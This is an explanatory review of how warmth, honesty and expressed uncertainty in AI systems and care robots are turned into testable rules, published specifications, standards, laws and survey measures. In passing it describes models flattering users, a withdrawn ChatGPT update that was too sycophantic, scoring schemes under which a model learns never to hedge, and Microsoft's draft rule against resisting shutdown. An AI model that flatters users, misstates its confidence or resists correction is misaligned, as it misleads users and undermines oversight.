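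### SLEEC rules: when, then, unless

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules are more precise. Each rule states what a system must do in a given situation and which circumstances change that duty. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) work through an example by Beverley Townsend and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2022. In a nursing home, a user asks a robot to open the curtains. The robot must open them unless the user is undressed. If the user is undressed, it must leave them closed and explain why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it must open them.

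Troquard and colleagues translated such sentences into classical logic so that a computer can reason about them. "A unless B" turns out to mean only "if not B, then A". On its own it leaves open what should happen when B is true, and the words "in which case" fill that gap. The curtain rule then becomes three separate duties:

| The user asks for open curtains and is | The robot must |
|---|---|
| Dressed | Open them |
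| Undressed and not highly distressed | Leave them closed and explain why |
| Undressed and highly distressed | Open them |

Here, responding to distress is part of what the robot does, and a soft voice isn't mentioned. People could reasonably dispute the last row, since a distressed person may later be embarrassed that the robot opened the curtains. Logic can show that the three duties don't contradict each other, but people have to decide whether the duties are right.

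*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team can arrive at such rules. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers, users and others first choose the principles that matter, such as respect for autonomy. They then find a concrete proxy for each principle. For autonomy, this could be asking for a person's assent. Next, the team links the proxy to something the robot can do, such as recognising a spoken "no", and writes a rule around it. If the robot lacks an ability that a rule needs, the team has to add it, change the plan or abandon the project.

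Their example is a prototype home-care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One of its rules reads:

> when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater

A tester can check this rule with a clock. Two other rules cover emergencies. If a smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If it finds the user on the floor, it must call within four minutes if she assents, and must not call during that time if she doesn't.

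Each rule seems sensible alone, but together they can be impossible to obey. Suppose the user falls at noon and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01. The alarm rule requires a call by 12:03, and the fall rule forbids one until 12:04. Calinescu and colleagues describe software that finds such conflicts by translating the rules into a formal language and searching for situations in which the robot can't obey both. They resolve this one by shortening the ban to one minute. If an alarm sounds after the fall, the robot then always has at least a minute in which to call.

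The software can also detect redundancy, where obeying one rule always means obeying another. A second tool checks the whole set of rules for behaviour that they wrongly permit or prevent. It showed that the fall rule would stop the robot from ever calling help for an unconscious user, because she can't assent. Calinescu and colleagues therefore made the ban on calling without assent apply only to responsive users, so the robot now has to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether anyone answers. But when they later describe how the finished robot applies this rule, they leave out the new condition. This small slip shows why a team should check the running system against the formal rule rather than a prose summary.

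None of these rules concerns how sure the robot sounds, but the form could handle that too. Here are two invented rules for the pill robot:

- when UserWorried then SayTabletIsRight within 1 minute
- when PoorCameraImage then not SayTabletIsRight within 5 minutes

The first rule is meant to provide warmth, and the second to keep the robot honest about its reliability. If the user becomes worried just after the robot records a poor image, the robot can't obey both rules. A conflict checker would report this before anyone built the robot. The designers could then decide that in poor light the robot should comfort the user by offering to read the label with her.

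### Negotiating values and enforcing rules

Finding a conflict doesn't settle whose interests should give way. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) added a step before the rules are generated, in which engineers record values such as autonomy as goals alongside the system's ordinary functions. Software then translates the goals and the tasks that serve them into SLEEC rules, so engineers can trace a conflict back to the values behind it.

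They tried this on a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs. The software found a conflict when a patient cut back her consent to monitoring while the system was still tracking her outdoors. Her new choice required the tracking to stop, but the monitoring goal required it to continue. Two requirements experts discussed what to do with the system's engineer, who explained that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main purpose. The group agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and removed the rule that would have stopped outdoor tracking.

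Silva Junior and colleagues set out to show that the method could bring the conflict into the open, and in this preliminary study it did. The result is less reassuring, because a patient asked for less monitoring and three technical people, with no patient among them, decided to keep the sensors on. If a system like this told patients in a kind voice that it respects their choices, the message would be misleading even though the system's rules were consistent.

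Once a team has agreed on rules, it still has to make the machine follow them. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built a separate program that monitors conditions around a robot and, when a rule applies, instructs the robot to carry out the duty it specifies. They wrote nine rules for a robot that supports diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre, and revised them after interviewing four academic experts. Several rules carry the label "empathetic". For example, if a patient does fewer repetitions than expected, the robot must encourage her. If it has already done so, it must ask how she wants to continue, and if the exercises have caused physical problems, it must suspend the session and alert a nurse.

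In 750 simulated cases, the program selected the correct duty every time, and the whole process took 76 milliseconds on average. De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, although that prototype didn't yet implement the time limits. The simulation is good evidence that software can apply such rules quickly and consistently, at least when it receives correct information about the situation. The simulation supplied that information directly, so it didn't test whether the robot's own cameras and microphones could capture it accurately.

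We can't infer much about empathy from the perfect score, because "encourage the user" is a single action in the program, and a bored "You can do it!" fulfils it as well as a cheerful one. De Sanctis and colleagues didn't measure whether encouragement comforted patients, annoyed them or led them to exercise for too long. Under another of their rules, the robot encourages a patient who complains of being tired, unless she prefers to exercise in silence. Tiredness can be a sign of low blood sugar. Two of the rules about food make an exception for low blood sugar, but this one doesn't. De Sanctis and colleagues leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program, but a tired patient may not look like a severe case.

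### From "shall be warm" to a clause someone can test

Standards bodies, lawmakers and AI developers set rules for how systems present themselves, but a team working on a single product can write a requirement that specifies what to measure in the product's users. In an invented example, a company is building a robot that reminds people to take their medicine, and the first draft of its requirement reads "The robot shall be warm."

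The team first decides that "warm" applies to the voice, and limits the requirement to spoken medicine reminders for people over 65 who live at home. To test whether the voice is warm, the team asks listeners to compare it with a neutral voice on a seven-point scale, using words such as "good-natured" and "sincere". The second draft requires the warm voice's average rating to be at least one point higher than the neutral voice's.

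This draft is testable, but the company can meet it just by making the robot charming. Some reminders will be wrong, for example when the user has already taken the dose. If a warm voice makes people less likely to notice these errors, the robot could pass the test and do more harm than one with a neutral voice. The team therefore adds that the warm voice must not raise acceptance of wrong reminders by more than 5 percentage points compared with the neutral voice. A person accepts a reminder if they follow it without checking it against a printed medicine plan.

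A further clause has to cover correct reminders. A voice so sugary that people ignored everything it said would easily meet the limit on wrong ones. The final version has three parts:

1. Listeners rate the warm voice at least one point warmer than the neutral voice.
2. The warm voice raises acceptance of wrong reminders by no more than 5 points.
3. The warm voice lowers acceptance of correct reminders by no more than 5 points.

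Testing the second part takes more people than one might expect. Suppose the team assigns each participant to one voice at random and gives each of them one wrong reminder. With the neutral voice, half of them accept it. The team wants at most a 5% chance of approving a voice that really raises acceptance by 5 points (a one-sided 5% test). It also wants an 80% chance of approving a voice that makes no difference at all (80% power). The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

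n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.05² ≈ 1,237

or about 1,240 per group and 2,480 in total. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The middle bracket measures how much individual answers vary, and 0.05 is the permitted rise.

With groups of this size, the warm voice would pass only if the observed rise stayed below about 1.7 points, or roughly 21 extra people. The observed rise must be well under 5 points because chance could hide part of the real effect. A voice with a true rise of 2 points meets the requirement but would often fail the test. The team would need about 3,430 people per group to give it the same 80% chance of passing.

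A small study could mislead the company. If it tests 100 people per group and finds exactly the same acceptance for both voices, the company might report "no significant difference" and consider the requirement met, even though the result is still compatible with a true rise of more than 11 points. The requirement should therefore state whether the company must show that the effect is small or only that the study found no significant effect.

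The team could recruit fewer people by accepting a wider limit. A limit of 10 points would require about 310 people per group, while one of 2 points would require about 7,730. Letting each participant hear both voices would usually reduce the number too, but people who catch one wrong reminder may become suspicious of the next. For safety, the "medicine" would have to be harmless or the whole task simulated. Participants would then have little to lose, so they might check less carefully than they would with their own heart tablets.

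The team can calculate what a 5-point limit would mean in use, though not whether it is the right limit. If 1,000 people each receive one reminder an evening for 100 evenings, and 3% are wrong, there will be 3,000 wrong reminders. At 50% acceptance, people will follow 1,500 of them with the neutral voice. A warm voice that only just met the limit would add 150. With the neutral voice, reducing the error rate from 3% to 2% would cut the number of wrong reminders people follow by about 500, so the company might do more good by spending on the robot's accuracy than on a better voice.

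## Published rules on how AI systems may present themselves

A company can loosen its own unpublished limits on how warm a system sounds without telling customers, but published rules are harder to change unnoticed. AI developers publish behaviour specifications that state how their models should act and speak, standards bodies write voluntary standards, and legislators pass laws. Many of these rules cover friendliness, expressions of doubt or disclosure that the speaker is a machine, but few link how a system presents itself to how often it is right.

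### Three developers' documents

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times since. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as written mainly for people, including employees, users and policymakers, who can point to a passage when a model surprises them. The company usually aims to keep the Spec zero to three months ahead of how its models behave, so it partly describes behavior that OpenAI is still working toward.

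Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company was moving away from a simple list of rules. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith wrote most of the constitution, and several Claude models contributed. *Claude's constitution* is written primarily for Claude itself, so it favours precision over easy reading.

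On 14 September 2026, Microsoft opened a public consultation on a draft code for its own models, announced in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The code starts from the premise that "people matter more than AI", and Reece (2026) reads it as rejecting the idea that AI could one day be humanity's peer. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the draft requires that models never resist correction or shutdown, communicate in ways people can understand, and treat any violation of the code as a failure. THE Journal reported in September that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

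### Warmth

OpenAI treats warmth as a default, meaning what a model does when nobody has asked for anything else. Some defaults change more easily than others. Tone and style can shift with the conversation without a request, so a user who writes curtly may get curt replies. Truthfulness and objectivity can change only if someone explicitly asks, because OpenAI doesn't want them to "drift based on vibes". A user can still ask for a one-sided speech, but the model shouldn't give one just because the conversation is friendly.

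In the Spec, OpenAI asks the assistant to be warm and not to lie. When the two conflict, the assistant should be polite but not tell white lies that could amount to sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) and harm the user's interests. For example, it could praise an effective image in a user's weak poem, but it couldn't call the poem ready for a publisher.

Anthropic's constitution rules out all white lies, including the common one of claiming to like a disappointing present. OpenAI's explanation is less strict, leaving some doubt about whether a white lie is acceptable if it flatters nobody and does no harm. A rule without exceptions is easier to test because the tester doesn't have to decide whether a particular lie was good for the user.

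Both companies also try to limit what their models use warmth for. OpenAI commits to optimising replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, while helping the person find support elsewhere. An outsider can't easily check OpenAI's promise from conversations alone, since a reply that keeps someone talking may be helpful, manipulative or both.

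Microsoft's guidance for interface designers, *Responsible AI*, requires that while a user waits for an answer, the interface show a message that describes what the AI is doing, not human-like filler. "Searching your 12 files" would comply, but "Hmm, let me have a think" presumably wouldn't. The first message may also be useful, because a user who knows that the right file isn't among the 12 has reason to doubt the answer.

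### Uncertainty

Anthropic's constitution calls for calibrated statements, which convey neither more nor less confidence than the evidence supports. OpenAI's February 2025 version of the Model Spec ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

The ranking seems sensible, but it doesn't settle how often a model should hedge. Suppose a developer turns it into points for training, in one of two invented ways:

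| Outcome | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 2 | 2 |
| Hedged and right | 1 | 1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −1 | −1 |
| Confident and wrong | −4 | −2 |

Under either scheme, a hedged answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. Under scheme A, a confident answer earns 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4. A model therefore scores best under scheme A by giving no answer when p is below 50%, hedging between 50% and 75%, and sounding sure above 75%, so users can infer from its tone roughly how likely the answer is to be right.

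Under scheme B, a confident answer earns 4p − 2, twice as much as a hedged one. Whenever hedging scores better than silence, a confident answer scores better still, so the best-scoring model never hedges. Both schemes follow OpenAI's ranking, but only scheme A produces useful expressions of doubt. Anyone who wants to know whether a model's confidence is informative therefore has to examine its answers rather than rely on the written rule.

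Microsoft tells designers never to present AI output as fully reliable. Designers must always attach an approved disclaimer, make sources easy to verify, and add friction (small obstacles that prompt people to think before they act). Following a source link can show the user whether a particular answer is wrong, which a standard disclaimer can't do.

Microsoft's draft code goes further in one respect by barring models from hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). Seeing the reasoning could help an expert find a faulty step, but it probably wouldn't help a patient find one.

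### Claims about the system's own nature

A specification has to cover how an AI system answers users who ask whether it is a machine, and how it answers those who ask whether it feels anything. On the first question, Anthropic's constitution prohibits Claude from ever denying that it is an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even if a company has given it a human name and personality.

The second question has no agreed answer. OpenAI's 2025 versions of the Model Spec told models not to claim confidently that they have or lack subjective experience. *Anthropic unveils new constitution for Claude emphasizing understanding over rule following* quotes Anthropic as wanting neither to overstate the likelihood that Claude's welfare matters morally nor to "dismiss it out of hand". The constitution also applies words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" to Claude. Anthropic's reason is that Claude learned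 from human text and will probably reason with human concepts anyway.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called this approach "really, really dangerous", according to eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’*. He worries that such language could lead users, and the model, to take generated replies as evidence of something more human than software. He had already described the general problem in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, where he imagines a system that isn't conscious but imitates consciousness so well that its claims sound just like a person's. He thinks developers could build one with existing technology and some that will mature within two or three years.

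Suleyman is right about presentation to the extent that a model's talk of discomfort is weak evidence that it feels any if its developer trained it on a text that mentions discomfort, but a trained denial is equally weak evidence that it feels none. OpenAI's neutral wording is the easiest to defend as a statement of what is known, though a lonely user may take "nobody is certain" to mean that the model does have feelings.

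### How a written trait becomes behaviour

Developers have three main ways of making a model follow a written rule such as "be warm", and they usually combine them.

One way to teach a model a rule is to show it example replies. People, or another model, write answers that fit the rule, and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) makes similar answers more likely. The Model Spec also contains examples, which usually pair a reply that complies with one that doesn't. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant reply provides a plan, while the other insists on discussing the ethics first. OpenAI includes few such examples and picks hard cases near the boundary of a rule. It considers a rule good if one reader can write an answer that another reader will recognise as clearly following or breaking it.

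Developers can also train on graded preferences. Raters, who may be people or models, compare two replies and choose the better one. A second model learns to give each reply a score that predicts these choices, and further training pushes the first model towards high-scoring replies. A common formula for the chance that raters prefer reply A to reply B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

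If raters pick a warm reply containing a mistake over a blunt correct one 60% of the time, the formula gives the warm reply a score about 0.4 higher, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like it. This can happen without any written instruction to prefer charm to accuracy, simply because the raters were in a hurry or didn't notice the mistake.

The quickest way to change how a model presents itself is a system prompt, which is text that a company places before the user's conversation. It can make a model chattier without retraining, and a business that builds a product on another company's model can write its own. OpenAI promises never to use system prompts to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but the promise doesn't cover products that other companies build.

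OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully follow the Spec. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach something inconsistent with it (in 2025 the company withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model too flattering). No training can cover every situation in real use. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

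### What developers publish about compliance

OpenAI released Model Spec Evals with its March 2026 article. It is a small set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI also published a chart showing how well successive models complied with each section. The company believes the chart shows real improvement, but acknowledges that a small part of the rise comes from judging older models by newer rules. It had already shared some early results in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which accompanied an earlier revision.

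Testing many rules with only a few examples of each can reveal the rules a model often breaks, but it is likely to miss rare failures. If a model tells a harmful white lie in 1 of every 100 relevant conversations, five scenarios have about a 5% chance of catching it. A tester would need about 300 scenarios for a 95% chance. With hundreds of millions of users, a fault that rare would still affect many people. OpenAI also runs more targeted tests of truthfulness, sycophancy and personality.

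Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution, for example in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. This is useful, but Anthropic chooses which tests to run and how to describe the failures. As of September 2026, Microsoft hadn't yet trained a model on its draft, so it couldn't report on compliance.

A company may publish one specification and use another. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* argues that a developer's claim to have published the full text means little unless it commits to keeping the public text complete. The commenter also wants to see the rules for models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI has since written that its Model Spec doesn't contain every internal policy distinction, though it should be fully consistent with the behaviour the company intends. Outsiders can test that consistency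 only for models they can use.

### IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7014

The IEEE, an international engineering association, has published two standards that directly concern how AI systems present themselves. One of them, IEEE 7001, is about transparency and is free to read. AI Standards Hub's *IEEE 7001-2021* gives its publication date as 4 March 2022 and its scope as all autonomous systems, from care robots to medical diagnosis software.

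The standard divides people into five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, each group has five levels of transparency, from minimally acceptable to stringent. A team can choose its levels before building a system, and an assessor can determine which levels an existing system reaches.

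In a draft of the standard, the levels for users were roughly as follows. The right-hand column applies them to the pill robot.

| Level | What the user gets | In the pill robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documentation with general principles and example situations | A leaflet on how the camera checks a tablet |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A practice session with sweets |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system just did | "Why did you bring this one?" |
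| 4 | An answer, on request, about what it would do in a given situation | "What would you do if the light failed?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs | A commentary that becomes more detailed when she seems unsure |

The standard's levels are much more precise than "the robot shall be transparent", and an assessor can check whether each feature exists. But the levels cover a robot's explanations of its actions, and a robot that explains itself fluently can still bring the wrong tablet. A level 5 commentary in a kind voice might even make a user overconfident in the robot. A designer who adopts the standard would still need to test separately what users believe about the robot.

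IEEE 7014, published in 2024, covers emulated empathy. It sets out ethical considerations and practices for designing and using systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and other mental states. If the pill robot softens its voice when its camera detects a worried face, its designers would have to consider how well the robot can recognise worry, what happens to the recording, and whether the user takes the soft voice for real concern. The standard is mainly a guide to responsible design. It has no levels like those in IEEE 7001, so two teams could both follow it and produce robots with very different manners.

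SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules could turn some of these considerations into requirements that software can check. Neither standard binds a company unless a contract or regulator requires it to comply, or the company commits to complying.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has four provisions that matter here, and they don't all start at the same time.

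Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. A warm voice alone is very unlikely to break it. A maker that had its system say "I'm sure" to discourage returns would be a clearer case, but even then someone would have to show that the phrase seriously impaired people's ability to make an informed decision.

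Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The notice must be clear and must come no later than the first interaction. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date this requirement starts to apply.

The other two provisions apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as certain AI in medical devices, recruitment and education. Under Article 13, the provider must state in the instructions the accuracy it has tested, the metrics it used, and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without questioning it. Under the original Act, these duties would start in August 2026 for many high-risk systems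 and in August 2027 for those built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an honest display of reliability, but the instructions it requires are for "deployers", a term that excludes people who use a system privately. A care home would receive the pill robot's accuracy figure, but a woman who bought the robot for her own flat might not.

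China addressed warmth more directly in December 2025, when its Cyberspace Administration published draft measures for services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft was open for comment until 25 January 2026, so the binding text may differ. It requires providers to make clear that the user is talking to an AI, and to repeat this in a pop-up when someone shows signs of excessive dependence. Providers must also suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft prohibits emotional manipulation and designing services with the goal of replacing human contact.

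California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not ordinary customer service bots. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give a clear notice that it is AI. The operator must also remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

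### Honest displays and labels

The rules differ most in whether what a user sees has to vary with how reliable the system is:

| Rule | What the user sees | Varies with reliability? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic on uncertainty | Wording that fits the strength of the answer | Yes, if the model complies | Yes, with questions whose answers are known |
| Microsoft's disclaimer | A fixed label | No | Yes, at a glance |
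| IEEE 7001, user levels | Explanations of actions | Not necessarily | Yes, with access to the system |
| EU accuracy instructions | A test result, for professional users | For the system as a whole | Only by repeating the test |
| EU and California notices | A statement that the system is AI | No | Yes |
| China's draft reminders | Notices triggered by dependence or long use | No, they depend on the user | Partly |
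| EU ban on manipulation | Nothing in particular | No | With difficulty |

The rule that best helps a user judge a single answer is voluntary. The legal duties that are easiest to enforce mostly concern labels, because an inspector can see within a minute whether a notice exists. Checking whether how confident a model sounds matches how often it is right takes many questions and some statistical analysis.

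Critics can fairly object that labels do little. Nearly everyone who opens a chatbot app knows that it's a chatbot, and people soon stop reading a label that never changes. If Damiano and Dumouchel are right about emotional cues, the label may not weaken the effect of a kind voice either. A company might even use the label as an excuse, by saying that it warned its users.

The objection is strong when labels are meant to reduce overreliance, but much weaker when they are meant to stop people from mistaking a machine for a person. Someone who answers the phone and hears a natural-sounding voice may not know it is a machine, and one sentence can correct that. A duty to disclose also gives regulators and injured users a specific rule to cite. China's triggered reminders avoid part of the problem because they appear when something has changed, but they work only if the provider is able and willing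 to detect dependence in its own customers.

Legislators could ask for more than a label without defining warmth. A law could require an independent count of how often a system sounds sure when it is right and how often it sounds sure when it is wrong, and make the developer publish both figures for the version customers use. Testers would have to agree on what counts as "sounding sure" and keep their questions secret so that developers couldn't train their systems on them.

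## Surveys: which qualities people see in machines and how they are measured

Researchers usually ask survey participants to rate a machine on words such as "warm" or "competent". These ratings measure how people perceive the machine, but not whether that perception is accurate or whether people will act on it.

### Warmth and competence in judgments of AI

*Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) tested whether the stereotype content model, which Fiske had helped develop for social groups, also fits machines. Its nine studies included 3,300 people recruited from two websites that pay participants.

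Three studies of 30 people each compared AI systems, such as a virtual assistant, with ordinary tools that do similar jobs. Participants saw more intentions and goals in the AI systems and were more inclined to be polite to them, but did not feel more grateful to them.

Ninety-nine people described systems such as Siri, AlphaGo and the Roomba vacuum cleaner in their own words, and software sorted the words by topic. On average, 9.4% of a description concerned warmth and 10.7% concerned competence. When another 113 people wrote about AI in hiring, health care, education and facial recognition, 8.5% concerned warmth and 11.5% concerned competence. Competence came ahead of warmth in both groups, whereas warmth usually comes first when people describe each other. The software counted moral words as warmth, so a complaint that a system was "untrustworthy" raised the warmth total as much as a remark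 that it was friendly.

In the sixth study, 154 people rated, from 1 to 5, how most Americans see each system. The questions were worded this way to discourage polite answers.

| Kind of system | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | 3.11 | 3.68 |
| Recommender systems | 2.70 | 3.27 |
| Game opponents | 2.66 | 3.65 |

Systems that seemed to share people's interests also seemed warmer, and systems that seemed more independent also seemed more competent. To test whether one impression causes the other, McKee and colleagues wrote short descriptions of an invented system called Rho and varied the details:

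- **Shared interests (901 people).** Some read that Rho found it rewarding to help people with their goals, and others that it pursued different goals. The helpful version scored 3.31 for shared interests, against 3.15. Through this difference, the description raised warmth by only about 0.09 points.
- **Autonomy (903 people).** Some read that Rho could act without a prompt, and others that it had to wait for one. Perceived autonomy rose from 2.80 to 3.42, and through it competence rose by about 0.23 points.

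In the last study, 1,040 people played two rounds of a game for money with a trained AI agent. Each player started each round with 10 tokens and could give any number to the other, who received five times as many. If both gave everything, each ended with 50 tokens, but if one gave everything and the other gave nothing, the giver ended with none and the other with 60. McKee and colleagues trained three agents whose rewards matched the human player's to different degrees. In half the games, the participant had to click a button before the agent would choose.

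Before seeing what the agent had given them, participants rated the most closely aligned agent 3.08 for warmth and the least aligned 2.26. Agents that acted without a click scored 3.68 for competence, compared with 3.36 for agents that needed one.

These two results have different implications for calibration. The warmth ratings tracked something useful, because an agent's reward scheme governed how much it shared. After two rounds of play, the scheme accounted for 31% of the variation in warmth ratings, up from 9% at the start. The button affected how competent an agent seemed, although it had no effect on the agent's skill. McKee and colleagues conclude that people see systems operating independently of human direction as more competent, but they tested this by varying whether the system needed a prompt, which is a much narrower change than removing human oversight.

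Warmth ratings also predicted how many tokens people gave. Each extra point raised the odds of giving a token by 16% in the first round, so someone who would otherwise have given 5 tokens would give about 5.4. Competence ratings had no detectable link with giving in the first round and a weaker link than warmth in the second.

### Which agent people want to play with

The game gave participants only two decisions to judge an agent by. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2024) used a longer game, Coins, in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, first presented in 2022. Two players move around a small room collecting coins in their own colour or the other player's. Collecting any coin earns a player one point, but collecting one in the other player's colour also takes two points from that player.

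Two of the four agents had learned to pursue only their own points, and the other two had learned to value both players' points. One agent of each type played normally, while the other made a random move half the time. In total, 501 people played and rated how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" their partners were. In the first two studies, they compared pairs of agents. In the third, each person met one agent and then chose whether to play again with it or alone.

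McKee and colleagues compared three ways of predicting these preferences. The numbers below measure how well each did, from 0 (no use) to 1 (perfect). The third study used a different formula, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Study | People | From which agents they met | From their own score | From their ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 2, with no negative points | 99 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
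| 3, play again or alone | 301 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Participants' ratings of the agents were the better predictor of their preferences in every study, mainly because of the warmth ratings. In the third study, a warmth rating one point higher roughly doubled the odds that someone would play with the agent again. People tended to prefer agents they saw as more competent less in the first two studies, while perceived competence made no detectable difference in the third.

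McKee and colleagues hadn't expected this and suggest that their instructions may have made people see the game as a contest. Another simple explanation is that, under the rules, a selfish agent that plays well takes more of a participant's coins. Participants did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one. One wrote of an opponent, "I felt anger and hatred towards this green character."

People's scores still predicted their preferences, so the result doesn't mean that they ignore performance. Warmth ratings also partly reflect how an agent behaved, including which coins it took. Someone who disliked an agent for any reason might also have rated it less warm, which would make ratings look like better predictors than they are.

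### What the questionnaires ask

The word "warmth" covers different things in different questionnaires. The Robotic Social Attributes Scale, which Carpinella, Wyman and colleagues published in 2017, asks how closely people associate 18 words with robots:

| Dimension | Words |
|---|---|
| Warmth | happy, feeling, social, organic, compassionate, emotional |
| Competence | capable, responsive, interactive, reliable, competent, knowledgeable |
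| Discomfort | scary, strange, awkward, dangerous, awful, aggressive |

The Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS) defines warmth as whether another party intends to help or harm, but most of its warmth items measure whether the robot seems to have feelings. A manipulative robot with a trembling voice could therefore score higher on warmth than a plain one built entirely for its user's benefit. HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024), an expert review, gives the scale credit on 11 of 13 points but not on whether its items capture the definition. The competence items include "reliable", so a competence score can't separate a skilled but erratic robot from a limited but consistent one.

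The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust does separate them. Ullman and Malle (2019), in *MDMT*, their guide to the questionnaire, explain that a person can trust a robot because it is reliable, capable, ethical or sincere. Each quality has four items:

| Broad kind of trust | Quality | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | reliable, predictable, consistent, someone you can count on |
| Performance | Capable | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous |
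| Moral | Sincere | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic |
| Moral | Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity |

None of the 16 items is about friendliness, which makes the measure useful for studying a warm voice. A researcher could test whether the voice raises only ratings of sincerity or also raises ratings of reliability, even though a warm voice is not evidence that a system is reliable.

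The evidence that people distinguish the four qualities is weaker. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle tested whether each could rise or fall separately, using 798 people and 32 versions of a scenario. Ullman's later research supported the two broad kinds of trust but divided them into five qualities, adding benevolence and transparency. HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) notes that the publication introducing the 16 items reported no test of whether they measure what they should (validity). It also notes that much of the supporting detail for the newer version was in Ullman's dissertation rather than the published paper.

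### Separate scores for trust and distrust

Researchers most often measure trust in AI with a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation. It has seven items about trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five about distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". People rate each item from 1 to 7. Jian, Bisantz and Drury treated distrust as the opposite of trust, so many researchers reverse the distrust scores and average all 12.

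An overall score can hide the differences that matter most for calibration. Suppose one user averages 6 on the trust items and 5 on the distrust items, and another averages 4 and 2.2. Both get an overall score of 4.75, although the first user reports both more trust and more distrust than the second.

Scharowski and colleagues tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One of the two systems worked well and the other failed: the car seemed not to slow for a pedestrian at a crossing, or the chatbot gave answers such as that the sky is brown. The researchers then checked whether the answers fitted a single underlying attitude or two separate ones:

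| Measure of fit | Usual standard | One attitude | Two attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (lower is better) | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR (lower is better) | 0.08 or below | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.95 or above | 0.887 | 0.952 |

Treating trust and distrust as a single attitude failed all three standards, while treating them as two attitudes met two of the three. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, so people who trusted a system more usually distrusted it less, but far from always. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. If distrust were just trust reversed, these two figures would be about equal in size.

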